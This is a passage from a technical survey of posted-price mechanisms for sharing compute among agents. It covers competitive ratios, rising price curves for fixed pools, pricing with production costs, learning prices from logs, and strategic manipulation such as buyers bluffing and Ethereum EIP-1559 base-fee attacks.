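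In the proof, an adversary looks at the sum of queue and charge on every machine before sending the next job, and uses a very small amount of time ε.

- **If two machines differ by more than ε,** the adversary sends a job that takes no time on the more expensive one, takes ε on the cheaper one and can't run anywhere else. The job picks the cheaper machine and adds ε of work that a scheduler would have avoided. If this happens often enough, the needless work alone ruins the ratio.
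- **If all the machines are nearly equal,** the adversary sends a job that takes 1 unit of time on machine 1 and 1 + 2ε on any other. The job picks machine 1. After *m* such jobs, machine 1 has *m* units of work, whereas a scheduler could have given each machine one job and finished in 1 + 2ε.

Unequal prices therefore send some jobs to the wrong machine, and equal prices let jobs pile up on one machine. Randomizing the prices doesn't avoid the bound, which holds even against an adversary who must fix the whole sequence in advance.

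Bender, Desai and colleagues (2024) review this line of research in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms for Online Set Cover* and know of no other problem where posted prices do worse than central decisions by more than a constant factor. But this exception matters for shared deployments, where jobs may well differ in which hardware suits them.

### Which decisions prices can reproduce

Most of these schemes take an algorithm that makes good decisions and set prices that lead agents to make the same decisions. For some algorithms no such prices exist, usually because the algorithm is not monotone. Roughly, an algorithm is monotone if making a request better suited to an option never causes that option to lose the request.

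In *Competitively Pricing Parking in a Tree*, Bender, Krishnan and colleagues (2020) prove that on a street network without loops, posted prices can reproduce a parking algorithm if and only if it is monotone. An algorithm is monotone if moving a driver's destination closer to a space, along the route to it, never lowers the chance that the driver gets that space. For machines of different speeds, the corresponding condition is that a larger job never goes to a slower machine than a smaller job would.

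This rules out some very good algorithms. Arndt and colleagues point to a deterministic algorithm for parking on a line, which has a logarithmic ratio but which prices cannot reproduce.

Many online algorithms, including Slow-Fit, guess the total cost and double the guess when it proves too low. This technique is also hard to use with posted prices, because a request that pushes the cost above the guess gets different treatment from the others, and the operator has to post prices before knowing whether the next request will do that. Arndt and colleagues treat a driver who would trigger the doubling as if the destination were a nearby point that would not. Such drivers are rare, so handling them somewhat badly adds little to the total cost.

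The parking problem is only partly solved on networks with branches. Bender, Krishnan and colleagues have good prices for a special case in which a single car must move each time its space closes. For the full problem, known prices achieve a polylogarithmic ratio on "spiders," networks where several streets meet at one junction. Arndt and colleagues name doubling as a major hurdle to extending this result to general trees.

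### Response times, priorities and shared purchases

The makespan measures only when the last job finishes, so it is a crude goal for a system that runs all day. *Minimizing Maximum Flow Time on Related Machines via Dynamic Posted Pricing* (Im, Moseley and colleagues, 2017) considers a company whose employees compete for its internal servers. Jobs arrive over time, and the company wants to limit the longest time that anyone waits between submitting a job and getting the result. When everyone picks the machine that would finish their job soonest, the longest wait can be on the order of *m* times the best possible. Posted prices keep it within a constant factor of the best possible.

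The underlying algorithm from Im and colleagues has a ratio of 12.5 and places each job as soon as it arrives, which posted prices require. The best previous algorithm had a ratio of 13.5 but collected jobs into batches before placing them, so it was still unknown whether immediate placement could achieve any constant ratio. Im and colleagues conclude that in this setting, a manager who sets prices has essentially the same power as one who assigns every job directly.

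In *Prompt Scheduling for Selfish Agents*, Eden, Feldman and colleagues (2018) minimize the sum of all completion times, which increases sharply when a long job delays many short ones. Suppose a job of 100 minutes joins an empty queue just before ten jobs of 1 minute each. The completion times add up to 1,155 minutes if the jobs run in order of arrival, but only 165 minutes if the short jobs run first.

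When all agents are equally impatient, the operator can limit the delays they impose on each other without charging them. It posts a menu of time slots of different lengths, built from a pattern that begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4. Long slots come up only after many short ones, so a long job has to wait and leaves room for short jobs that arrive later. The competitive ratio grows with the logarithm of the longest job's length, and no method that gives each job a definite slot on arrival can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

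Charges become necessary when some agents are in more of a hurry than others. The models of machines and vans above add the charge to time or distance, which assumes that every agent trades money for time or distance at the same rate. If a minute is worth 1 cent to one agent and 20 cents to another, a 10-cent charge matters as much as 10 minutes of delay to the first but only half a minute to the second. Eden and colleagues let each agent have its own cost of delay and keep it private. The operator charges for early slots, so patient agents choose later ones and leave room for urgent jobs that haven't arrived yet. The guarantees are weaker, with ratios that involve the logarithms of both the number of jobs and the highest cost of delay.

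Prices can also get agents to buy something that others will use. In online set cover, any of several items can satisfy a request, and an item, once bought, also serves all later requests that it covers. For example, a hundred agents might each need a different record from a data vendor that charges $1 for a single record and $1.01 for the whole database. Each agent buys the cheapest item that meets its need, so together they spend $100.

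Bender and colleagues use prices to imitate an algorithm that counts each request toward the purchase of every item that would have met it. In the example, the first agent buys its record for $1, which also counts as $1 toward the database. The database is now 1 cent short of its price, so before the second agent arrives, the operator adds a surcharge to single records that makes the database the cheaper choice. The second agent buys it, and nobody has to buy anything again. The total is $2.01, compared with $1.01 for the best plan. In general, the ratio of the total to that of the best plan is at most the largest number of items that could satisfy any one request, which is 2 here. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee a ratio that grows more slowly with that number.

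## How should a price rise as shared capacity fills up?

A pool of prepaid credit or machine time can run out, so the price also affects which tasks get a share. If the operator knows only the range of values requests may have, the best price stays at the bottom of that range until part of the pool is gone. It then rises exponentially and reaches the top of the range as the last unit sells. An operator that can forecast demand needs to raise the price much less, and with a large pool a static price can be nearly optimal.

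Selling too cheaply in the morning can leave nothing for more important tasks later, but if the operator holds out for tasks that never come, the pool goes to waste. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Online Resource Allocation*, work out the best compromise for a supplier with a fixed capacity. Requests arrive one at a time, and each asks for a small share of the capacity. The value of a request per unit of capacity is private, but it always lies between a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*. The price *p*(*y*) depends only on *y*, the share of capacity already sold. If supplying the resource costs nothing extra, the best price is

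- *p*(*y*) = *L* until *y* reaches 1/*a*, and
- *p*(*y*) = *L* · e<sup>*ay* − 1</sup> from there until the capacity is full,

where *a* = 1 + ln(*U*/*L*). The number *a* is also the competitive ratio. Only earlier sales affect the price, so honest choice remains a dominant strategy for each arriving agent.

### A pool of 1,000 searches

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 searches a day, already paid for, and a search can be worth anything from 1 to 16 cents. Then *a* is 1 + ln 16, or about 3.77. The price stays at 1 cent until agents have used 26.5 percent of the pool, then doubles each time they use another 18.4 percent.

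| Share of pool used | Price per search | Least value secured so far | Best plan if requests worth this price could fill the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.5% | 1 cent | $2.65 | $10.00 |
| 50% | 2.4 cents | $6.43 | $24.26 |
| 75% | 6.2 cents | $16.52 | $62.31 |
| 100% | 16 cents | $42.41 | $160.00 |

In every row, the last column is 3.77 times the one before it. The agent whose five searches are worth 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0.5 cents would make three searches when the pool is half used, one when it is three-quarters used, and none once the price passes 10 cents.

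The simplest test is a day when every request is worth exactly 1 cent. The operator sells 265 searches, the price rises above 1 cent, and nobody buys again. The agents get $2.65 of value from a pool that could have given them $10, so the ratio is 3.77. The remaining searches go unsold because the higher price reserves them for more valuable requests, and none arrive that day.

The guarantee also holds for any other day. Suppose the day ends with the price at *p*. Prices never fall, so every request that an agent gave up because of the price was worth at most *p* per search, and requests worth more were filled. Allocating the pool with hindsight could therefore add at most *p* for each search in the pool. The curve rises just slowly enough that the payments collected by the end of the day are at least *p*/*a* for each search in the pool, and the buyers' value is at least what they paid.

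### Why no rule can guarantee more

Now suppose requests come in five waves, each large enough to fill the pool. A search is worth 1 cent in the first wave and 2, 4, 8 and 16 cents in the next four. The requests may stop after any wave, and the operator cannot predict when.

A rule with ratio *c* must have secured at least 1/*c* of the best possible total at every point where the requests might stop. In the first wave, this takes 1/*c* of the pool. Each later wave doubles the best total, so the rule must double the value it has secured. The new requests are worth twice as much per search as the last ones, so this takes another 1/(2*c*) of the pool. Over five waves, the rule needs 1/*c* + 4/(2*c*) = 3/*c* of the pool, so *c* must be at least 3. If the values rise in many small steps instead of doubling, the requirement approaches (1 + ln 16)/*c*, so *c* must be at least 3.77.

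This argument also applies to a central scheduler that sees each request's true value. Tan and colleagues credit the logarithmic bound to earlier work on the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing what to pack into a limited space. They also show that with rising supply costs, any online algorithm with a given ratio implies a price curve with the same ratio. So for a single pool, posted prices don't have the disadvantage they have when jobs choose among very different machines.

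### What a static price loses

At a static price of 1 cent, the first 1,000 requests use up the whole pool. If they are worth 1 cent each and another 1,000 worth 16 cents each arrive later, the agents get $10 of value, a sixteenth of the $160 that was possible. With the rising price and the same demand, the first group buys 265 searches and the second buys 735, for a total value of about $120.

A higher static price is even riskier. If the price is 4 cents and every request that day is worth 1 cent, nothing sells, so the ratio is unbounded.

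Choosing a static price at random partly fixes its shortcomings. Each morning, the operator picks a random share of the pool, looks up the price for that share on the curve, and posts it all day. The expected value is then again at least 1/3.77 of the best possible. But the results vary widely. On a day of 1-cent requests, the operator has a 26.5 percent chance of selling the whole pool and otherwise sells nothing.

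*Static Pricing for Online Selection Problem and its Variants* (2024) proves general limits for static prices. In this example, they are 16 for a fixed price and 3.77 for a random one. The paper also considers supply costs that rise with use but stay below the lowest value of any request. These costs worsen the guarantee for static prices and improve it for dynamic ones.

### Small requests, a known range and a single visit

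**The model assumes that each request is tiny compared with the pool.** If one agent could buy half the pool at 1 cent, the price would rise too late. *Welfare Maximization with Production Costs* (Huang and Kim, 2014) analyzes a pool of *k* indivisible units, from which each buyer takes at most one. For a single resource, its ratio is proportional to *k*((2*U*/*L*)<sup>1/*k*</sup> − 1). When *U* is 16 times *L*, this expression is 31 for one unit, 5 for five units and about 3.5 for a hundred. The model therefore suits a pool of a thousand searches much better than three GPUs that agents reserve by the day.

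**The operator also has to know *L* and *U*.** It can set the lower limit itself, as a minimum price, and turn away any request worth less. It has to guess the upper limit, and guessing high is safer. If the operator assumes 160 cents when no request is worth more than 16, the ratio rises from 3.77 to 6.08, and at least 38 percent of the pool stays unsold. If it assumes 16 cents and some requests are worth 160, the pool can sell out before they arrive, and the ratio can reach 37.7.

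**Each agent comes only once and makes a single request.** An agent that can return or split its request may be able to exploit the rising price.

The basic model also has one pool that never refills. For jobs that occupy machines over several time slots, Tan and colleagues give each slot its own price curve and charge each job the sum of its slots' prices. The guarantee then also depends on the number of slots.

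### When more capacity costs more

A fixed pool is an extreme case, in which the first 1,000 searches cost the operator nothing extra and the next is unavailable at any price. Often an operator can add capacity, but each addition costs more than the last, for example because it must rent more expensive machines. Blum, Gupta and colleagues study this case in *Welfare and Profit Maximization with Production Costs* (2011) and suggest that total value minus cost is a natural goal for a company allocating resources among its own units.

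Charging the cost of the next unit, the obvious rule, can produce no net gain. Suppose the first unit costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on. A hundred agents arrive in turn, each wanting one unit. The first values it at 1 cent, the second at 2 cents, and so on up to 100 cents. Another hundred agents follow, each valuing a unit at 100 cents. If agents buy when they break even, each of the first hundred buys a unit that costs exactly as much as the agent values it, so the net gain is zero. The next unit costs 101 cents, so none of the second hundred buys. Selling the first 100 units only to agents who value them at 100 cents would have produced a net gain of $49.50.

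Blum and colleagues instead price each unit at the cost of the unit twice as far along, a rule they call "twice-the-index." The first unit sells for 2 cents, the second for 4 and the fiftieth for 100. In the example, the agents with values of 2, 4, 6, up to 100 cents buy, and the net gain is $12.75. The best plan would gain 3.9 times as much.

Two is the best multiple when costs rise in a straight line. Suppose unit *y* costs *y* cents, the operator charges λ*y* cents for it, and *x* units have sold. The operator's profit is about (λ − 1)*x*²/2. At the final price of λ*x*, the most an operator with hindsight could have gained from the agents that didn't buy is about (λ*x*)²/2. Dividing this by the profit gives λ²/(λ − 1), which is smallest at λ = 2, where it equals 4. It is 4.5 at both λ = 1.5 and λ = 3.

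Blum and colleagues proved a ratio of 6 for such costs, after subtracting a small fixed amount from the value of the best plan. Some such subtraction is unavoidable when the operator has no estimate of the total value at stake. Huang and Kim lowered the ratio to just above 4 and proved that no online algorithm can do better than 4, even with randomness and access to each arriving agent's true value. Here too, keeping agents honest does not worsen the best achievable worst-case ratio.

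More generally, if the total cost of *y* units is proportional to *y<sup>s</sup>*, the best ratio is *s*<sup>*s*/(*s* − 1)</sup>. The operator can achieve it by charging *s* times the current marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). The ratio is 4 when *s* is 2 and about 5.2 when *s* is 3.

Twice-the-index fails when costs jump. With a fixed pool of 1,000 prepaid searches, it would give away the first 500, because the search twice as far along is also free, and leave the rest unsold, because there is no search twice as far along. Falling costs, such as volume discounts, are a problem for any rule. Blum and colleagues point out that the operator may have to sell at a loss at first, and the later buyers who would justify the loss may never come.

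### Costs and a capacity limit together

Most computing clusters have both rising costs and a hard capacity limit. *Online Combinatorial Auctions for Resource Allocation with Supply Costs and Capacity Limits* (Tan, Leon-Garcia and colleagues, 2020) shows that the ratio *s*<sup>*s*/(*s* − 1)</sup> still holds with such a limit as long as the highest value isn't too far above the marginal cost at full capacity. For *s* = 2, the paper's formula puts the threshold at about 3.1 times that cost. Beyond the threshold, the limit matters more than the cost, so the price has to climb more steeply and the best possible ratio gets worse.

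They also simulated 4,000 jobs, using arrival times and durations from a month of a Google computing cluster's records. Power cost rose with the cube of processor use, a cost curve for which the worst-case ratio is at least 5.2. In the simulation, the best plan was only about 1.12 to 1.22 times as good as the outcome under their prices. Twice-the-index pricing and marginal-cost pricing both did worse.

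In a harder test, with all the low-value jobs in the first half and the high-value ones in the second, the ratio for the new prices stayed below 1.4. In one such run, marginal-cost pricing filled the cluster early, while twice-the-index pricing held back too much capacity. The researchers drew job values at random because the records included only when jobs ran, not what they were worth. The simulation therefore shows that worst-case ratios can be very pessimistic, but not how the prices would perform with real values.

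The simulation also tested wrong guesses of the highest value. Underestimates never improved the results and sometimes worsened them. When values ranged very widely, a moderate overestimate improved the results.

### What a forecast is worth

The rising curve protects against any sequence of requests, including ones that an operator would never see in practice. An operator that knows how likely different values are can do better, by an amount that depends on the size of the pool.

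With only one unit to sell, an operator that knows the exact probabilities can still expect only about half of what it would get with hindsight. *Pricing for Online Resource Allocation* (Chawla, Miller and Teng, 2017) shows this with two buyers. Suppose the first values the unit at 1 cent, and the second values it at 100 cents with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise at nothing. The operator can expect 1 cent whether it sells to the first buyer or waits. With hindsight, it would get 100 cents when the second buyer wants the unit and 1 cent otherwise, an average of 1.99 cents. Feldman, Gravin and Lucier showed that static prices, the same for everyone, can always secure at least half of the value expected with hindsight for a broad class of preferences, which excludes those of buyers who need several items together.

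Agents often need several things together. Suppose one agent would pay 1 cent for any single hour on a machine, and another would pay 23.9 cents for all 24 hours but nothing for fewer. If the 24 hourly prices add up to no more than 23.9 cents, at least one is below 1 cent, so the first agent can buy that hour and block the second. If they add up to more, the second agent won't buy. Either way, hourly pricing can yield a total value of 1 cent instead of 23.9.

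Chawla and colleagues avoid this by pricing whole blocks of time, chosen using the known distributions of demand. If nobody wants more than *h* consecutive hours, their static prices achieve a ratio on the order of log *h*/log log *h*, and no online algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. With on the order of log *h* identical machines, the ratio no longer grows with *h*.

*Online Resource Allocation via Static Bundle Pricing* (2025) extends the approach to requests that each need a specific combination of up to *d* resources. With *B* copies of each resource, the ratio is on the order of *d*<sup>1/*B*</sup>. For *d* = 16, this expression falls from 16 with one copy to 4 with two and 2 with four.

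### One past example of each request

Operators rarely know the full distribution of demand. In *Single-Sample and Robust Online Resource Allocation*, Ghuge, Singla and Wang (2025) show that one past example of each request can be enough to set near-optimal prices if the pool is large. They consider *n* requests for *m* resources, where each request comes independently from its own unknown distribution and uses at most one unit of any resource. For any small ε, their prices secure at least 1 − ε of the expected value of the best allocation chosen in hindsight, provided the supply of every resource is at least a certain polynomial in 1/ε and log(*nm*/ε). If the operator knows the distributions, a supply on the order of log(*mn*/ε)/ε² is enough, so securing 95 percent of the best value instead of 90 takes roughly four times the supply.

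These prices don't simply rise as the pool fills up. They depend on whether use is ahead of schedule:

price = starting price × e<sup>δ × (units used so far − units expected by now)</sup>

Here δ sets how strongly the price reacts, and the expected use is the amount a near-optimal plan would have used by that point. Suppose that plan uses 40 percent of the pool by noon, and δ makes the price double for every 5 percent of the pool used beyond the plan. If agents have used 50 percent by noon, the price is four times its starting level. At 40 percent it equals the starting level, and at 30 percent it is a quarter of that. Under Tan and colleagues' curve, by contrast, a half-used pool has the same price at 9 a.m. as at 5 p.m.

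The starting price can be far off without much harm, but the schedule must be accurate to within a small fraction of the pool. Ghuge and colleagues also prove that the guarantee of 1 − ε still holds if an adversary raises the values of some requests. If some requests are entirely adversarial and the rest arrive in random order, the operator is still guaranteed 1 − ε of the value the rest offer.

A single sample gives a weaker guarantee when there is only one copy of each item. For the preferences that Feldman and colleagues studied, *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (2026) uses one sample per buyer to guarantee a fraction of the best value on the order of 1/log log *m*, where *m* is the number of items. With on the order of log log *m* samples, the approximation ratio is 2 + O(ε), close to what full knowledge of the distributions allows.

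### What an operator can learn from its logs

In these theorems, a sample is a complete request, including what each option would have been worth to the agent. Usage logs record only what agents used, so a log from a period of free use can show when demand usually arrives, but not which part of it a good plan would serve.

Logs from a period with posted prices are more useful, because each purchase decision shows whether something was worth its price to the buyer. *Learning Anonymous Pricing for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) uses this kind of evidence, which it calls pricing queries. With *n* queries for each of the *n* request distributions, it computes static prices that are the same for everyone and achieve a 1 − ε fraction of the best value. Each resource again needs a large supply, on the order of 1/ε² times a power of log(*mn*/ε).

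If a deployment receives 1,000 requests a day, each with its own distribution, and each day provides one observation per distribution, the operator needs 1,000 days of logs. It needs far fewer days if the requests fall into a few recurring types, because each day then provides many observations of every type.

An operator that has never charged for use is therefore in the position that Tan and colleagues describe. It can choose a minimum price, guess high for the maximum and let the price rise with use. After it has tried different prices on similar days, its logs can support a static price for a large pool. It should still keep the rising curve for days when the forecast is likely to fail, because the curve's guarantee doesn't depend on requests being independent of each other. The forecasting results mostly do assume independence, which a shared deadline or an outage that makes every agent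 retry at once would violate.

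## When does the guarantee fail even for perfectly rational agents?

The guarantee covers one request at a time. An agent facing fixed charges can do no better than take its favorite option if the choice affects nothing else it cares about. A rational agent may choose a different option if a purchase changes its later prices, if it can choose when to buy, if its purchases share a budget, or if other agents' requests delay its own.

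### When today's use sets tomorrow's price

If an operator learns its prices from usage logs, agents have a reason to change their usage to influence later prices. Suppose a search is worth 10 cents to an agent and costs 6 cents today. The agent will need ten more searches tomorrow, and buying one today will raise the price of each of those by 0.6 cents. Today's search therefore costs the agent 12 cents in total, so the agent is better off skipping it. If the search really costs the deployment 6 cents, skipping it loses 4 cents of net gain.

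The proof still holds for today's list of charges, which the agent cannot change. It doesn't cover tomorrow's list, which the agent can.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who repeatedly makes offers to the same buyer, as happens in online advertising. Standard learning algorithms are designed to earn nearly as much as the best fixed price would have earned, given the buyer's actual decisions. A buyer who knows this can refuse every price above some tiny amount. The algorithm then lowers its price because higher prices sell nothing, and the faster it learns, the sooner the buyer profits.

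For example, an operator might start at 8 cents and halve the price after each refusal. An agent wants 1,000 searches, one at a time, each worth 10 cents to it. If it buys whenever the price is below 10 cents, it nets 2 cents a search, or $20. If it refuses the first three offers, it gets the other 997 searches at 1 cent each and nets $89.73.

Only impatience discourages such a buyer from holding out for lower prices. Amin and colleagues give each round a weight, which is smaller for later rounds if the buyer prefers its gains sooner. They prove that in the worst case, any pricing algorithm loses revenue at least in proportion to the sum of these weights, compared with a seller who knows the buyer's distribution of values and posts the best fixed price. If the buyer doesn't discount the future, the sum equals the number of rounds, so the average loss per round doesn't shrink to zero, however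 many rounds there are. An agent working through one day's tasks has little reason to prefer a saving in the morning to one in the afternoon, so an operator that adjusts prices within a day will probably face buyers that barely discount the future.

The theorem is about the seller's revenue, which an operator may not care about. But the buyer's tactic is to refuse things that are worth more to it than their price, so it also leaves useful capacity idle.

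A price that never adapts removes the incentive, but it can't respond to changes in demand. Amin and colleagues point out that buyers can also safely choose honestly when prices depend only on earlier, different buyers. An operator could apply this by basing each agent's price on the use of all the others, but it would then have to tell agents apart and show them different prices. A heavy user's own use would also not affect its price, so an agent that accounts for nearly all the demand would see a price set as if the resource were almost idle.

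Other repairs make buyers lose more by bluffing. Amin and colleagues lower the price in small steps after refusals and never raise it, so a buyer has to forgo many purchases to get a much better price. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) shows that any such falling sequence can lose revenue on the order of √*T* over *T* rounds, even against an honest buyer. Its alternative searches for the right price much faster but repeats each refused price for several rounds before lowering it. A buyer with some impatience therefore loses more by lying, but when a buyer refuses honestly because the price is above its value, nothing sells until the repeats are over.

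### Ethereum's metered fee

Ethereum, a blockchain whose users share a limited supply of computation, has used an adaptive posted price since August 2021. It measures the computation in units of "gas" and processes transactions in blocks, one every 12 seconds. Under a rule known as EIP-1559, every transaction pays a base fee per unit of gas, and the fee changes after each block:

next base fee = current base fee × (1 + 1/8 × (gas used − target) / target).

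A block can hold twice the target, so the base fee rises by 12.5 percent after a full block and falls by 12.5 percent after an empty one. Roughgarden (2020), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, explains that the rule is based on gas used because the blockchain doesn't record the transactions that the fee kept out. The protocol destroys the base fee instead of paying it to the block's producer. Users can add a tip, which the producer keeps.

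Since the base fee depends only on earlier blocks, users face a posted price. In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021), Roughgarden proves that bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy except during a sudden spike in demand, when more users accept the base fee than the block can hold and they compete through tips. Each user then pays what it bids, so its best bid depends on the other bids. *Dynamic Posted-Price Mechanisms for the Blockchain Transaction Fee Market* (Ferreira, Moroz and colleagues, 2021) proposes drawing at random among the users who accept the price. This removes any reason to overbid, but an urgent transaction has no better chance than a trivial one. A shared deployment faces the same choice between competing bids and a random draw whenever its price lags behind demand.

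Both results assume that users and block producers care only about the next block. Roughgarden (2020) also considered longer horizons, and judged that the obstacles to manipulating the base fee looked as strong as under the auction that EIP-1559 replaced. In *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism*, Azouvi, Goren and colleagues (2023) find that manipulation can be profitable when producers plan ahead. A producer publishes an empty block, which lowers the base fee by an eighth. If it also produces the next block, it fills that one only to the target, so the fee stays low, and it collects most of the reduction as tips. If tips are normally 4 percent of the base fee and users keep half of the usual tip as their share of the gain, the attack is profitable for a producer that creates more than about 28 percent of blocks. Azouvi and colleagues note that one entity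 already held over 30 percent of the staking power that determines this share.

A large user can also start the attack by paying a producer to leave a block empty. If tips are the same and other users don't react, this is profitable for a user whose transactions would take up about a third of a normal block.

The operator of a shared deployment runs its own meter, so an agent has no block producer to bribe. But an agent can still lower the price by using less. Suppose an operator uses Ethereum's formula with a target of 1,000 searches an hour and a current price of 2 cents. One extra search raises the next hour's price by 2/8,000 of a cent. An agent that makes 400 searches an hour then pays an extra 0.1 cents an hour until other agents cut back enough to bring the price down. If that takes ten hours, the search really costs the agent 3 cents instead of 2. An agent that makes only 10 searches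 an hour would pay an extra 0.025 cents over those ten hours, which is small enough to ignore. The incentive to hold back is serious for a few large agents, or for one principal that runs many small ones.

Azouvi and colleagues suggest basing the fee on a weighted average of past blocks, in which older blocks count for less. An empty block then moves the fee less, which makes the attack much harder to profit from. The drawback is that the fee also responds more slowly to real changes in demand. If each block counts half as much as the one after it, the fee takes seven full blocks to double by their formula, instead of six.

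### Agents that can wait or rush

An agent does best to accept or refuse a price based on its true value when refusing means leaving for good, as *Online Posted Pricing with Unknown Time-Discounted Valuations* (2020) assumes. But many AI tasks can wait, so an agent that refuses a price may come back later.

Randomly drawn prices are harmless when each agent comes once, but an agent that can return can gain by waiting for a lower price. *Learning Revenue Maximization using Posted Prices for Stochastic Strategic Patient Buyers* (Mashiah, Attias and Mansour, 2022) gives an example in which the seller draws a new price between 0 and 1 on each of two days. A buyer who values the item at 1 should buy on the first day if the price is below 1/2 and otherwise wait, which lowers its average payment from 1/2 to 3/8. A buyer with a value of 0.6 should refuse a first price of 0.5, because buying would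 net it 0.1 and waiting nets it 0.18 on average. An operator would therefore be wrong to infer from this refusal that the buyer's value is below 0.5.

If midnight searches are cheap because the machines would otherwise stand idle, an agent that moves a routine task to midnight is doing what the price should encourage. But the best time to buy depends on how many other agents choose the same time, so no choice of time is dominant. And if a price falls for reasons unrelated to cost, agents delay useful work without reducing that cost.

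Agents can also save money by rushing their use at the end of a period. *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559* (Berger, Felten and Fritsch, 2026) works out the cheapest way to spread a fixed amount of use over a given period when the price follows an exponential version of the Ethereum rule. In typical cases, the cheapest plan is to wait until the price falls to its minimum, keep use exactly at the target for as long as possible, and then use the maximum until the period ends.

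Suppose the target is 100 searches an hour, the limit is 200, and each hour at the limit doubles the price. The price starts at its minimum of 1 cent a search. The only agent on the system needs 1,200 searches within ten hours. Making 120 an hour costs $24.21, because the price rises every hour. Making 100 an hour for eight hours and 200 an hour for the last two costs $14.00. Either way, the next agent has to pay the final price of 4 cents a search.

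Berger and colleagues respond by choosing a target and a rate of adjustment so that even the cheapest way to exceed a given level of use is prohibitively expensive. A lower target allows gentler adjustment, but the price starts to rise at lower levels of use. Some blockchains, including Robinhood Chain, use both a lower target with slow price adjustment for sustained use and a higher target with fast adjustment for bursts.

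If users are patient, the Ethereum rule can still allocate capacity well. *On the Welfare of EIP-1559 with Patient Bidders* (Babaioff and Nisan, 2025) studies transactions that lose no value by waiting. With an adjustment rate of 1/8 and some extra blocks at the end, the rule achieves at least 88 percent of the total value of the best schedule made in hindsight. If the highest value is 16 times the minimum price and a block can hold three times the target, 26 extra blocks are enough, however long the schedule. The theorem takes users' stated values as true, so it doesn't show that patient users will be honest. It also doesn't extend to a mix of patient and impatient users, for whom no online algorithm can come close to the best schedule in every case.

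In practice, some users hardly time their transactions to avoid high fees. *Intraday Gas Fee Heterogeneity on Ethereum* (Aldridge, Annaeva and colleagues, 2026) examined 62,142 transactions that seven firms made in the first three months of 2026. The average fee was about 16 cents at 11 p.m. UTC and 5 cents higher at noon. Yet the firms made 15 to 19 percent of their transactions in a cheap four-hour window, close to the 16.7 percent that an even spread over the day would give. Aldridge and colleagues point to settlement cycles and closing deadlines that leave some of the firms little choice. The hour also explained only about 1 percent of the variation in fees, so a firm that waited for a cheap hour could easily have landed in an expensive block.

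Coins.ph, which made most of the transactions, would have paid 43 percent less if every one had cost the average fee of its cheapest hour. By the paper's formula, this gap is what perfect scheduling would have saved, given hindsight about which hour was cheapest, but the paper treats it as a cost that scheduling cannot remove.

A fixed price removes buyers' reason to wait, and it need not reduce the seller's revenue. Mashiah and colleagues show that if buyers' patience is unrelated to their values, and those values follow a common type of distribution, no sequence of prices earns more than the best fixed price. They assume unlimited supply, so the result doesn't cover a pool that can run out.

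An operator with limited capacity can instead sell future time slots in advance. In *Online Revenue Maximization for Server Pricing* (2019), each job has a private value, a length and a maximum delay, and its owner picks the cheapest suitable option from a posted menu. If the price of a slot never falls as the slot approaches, an agent gains nothing by waiting to buy it. But the operator then can't offer last-minute discounts, so some slots will go unused that an agent would have bought at a lower price.

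### A budget that has to last

Under a budget cap, buying a search that is worth more than its price can be a mistake. Suppose the agent whose five searches are worth 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0.5 cents has a second task in the afternoon, with four searches worth 12, 8, 5 and 2.5 cents. At 2 cents a search and with no cap, it makes three searches in the morning and four in the afternoon.

With a spending cap of 10 cents a day, the agent can afford only five searches. If it again makes three in the morning, it can make only two in the afternoon, and it nets 29 cents over the day. If it stops after two in the morning, it can make three in the afternoon and nets 31 cents. The third morning search is worth more than its price, but paying for it leaves too little money for an afternoon search worth 5 cents.

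An agent under a cap should buy a search only if

value ≥ (1 + *k*) × price,

where *k* is the net gain that the last cent of budget could bring elsewhere. In the example, *k* can be anything from just above 0.5 to 1.5, so a search has to be worth somewhere between 3 and 5 cents to justify spending 2. (Automatic bidding software for advertisers uses similar scaling to stretch a budget.) With no cap, or one that never binds, *k* is zero and the usual rule returns.

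To know *k*, the agent has to forecast its own later tasks and the later prices, which depend on other agents. If light use by others lowers the afternoon price to 1 cent, the agent does best with three morning searches, for a total of 36.5 cents compared with 35.5 cents for two. If the afternoon price is 2 cents, two morning searches are best. The best morning choice depends on what others will do in the afternoon, so the agent has no dominant strategy even though the morning price is fixed.

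A cap can also cause overuse. If unspent budget expires at midnight and the agent gets no credit for saving it, money left at 11 p.m. is worth nothing to the agent, so it will pay 2 cents for a search worth half a cent.

The operator can let agents carry over or return unspent money. This removes the incentive to splurge late, but agents still need to forecast. The operator can also set the cap so high that it rarely binds, so agents base ordinary decisions on the price. Choosing honestly is then nearly always best, but a malfunctioning agent can spend much more before the cap stops it.

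### Delay caused by others

When agents wait in a queue, a request's value depends on how many others submit requests. Suppose a server handles 10 requests a minute on average and 8 a minute arrive at random times. In the standard model of such a queue, with randomly varying service times, the harm that one request does to the others follows in four steps:

1. With service rate μ and arrival rate λ, a request spends 1/(μ − λ) minutes in the system on average, which here is 0.5.
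2. The average number of requests in the system is λ/(μ − λ), or 4. This is also the total time that all requests together spend there per minute.
3. Raising the arrival rate slightly increases that total by μ/(μ − λ)² per extra request, or 2.5 minutes.
4. The extra request spends 0.5 of those minutes in the system itself. The other 2 minutes fall on other requests.

In general, a request adds λ/(μ − λ)² minutes for others, and this grows very quickly as the server fills up.

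| Arrivals per minute | Own time in system | Time added for others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| 8 | 0.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 9 | 1 minute | 9 minutes |
| 9.5 | 2 minutes | 38 minutes |

Suppose each request is worth 10 cents and each minute of delay costs the agent's principal 10 cents. If agents can't see the queue, submitting a request is worthwhile as long as the expected delay is under a minute, which is true when fewer than 9 requests arrive per minute. An agent's best choice therefore depends on how many others submit, so it has no dominant strategy.

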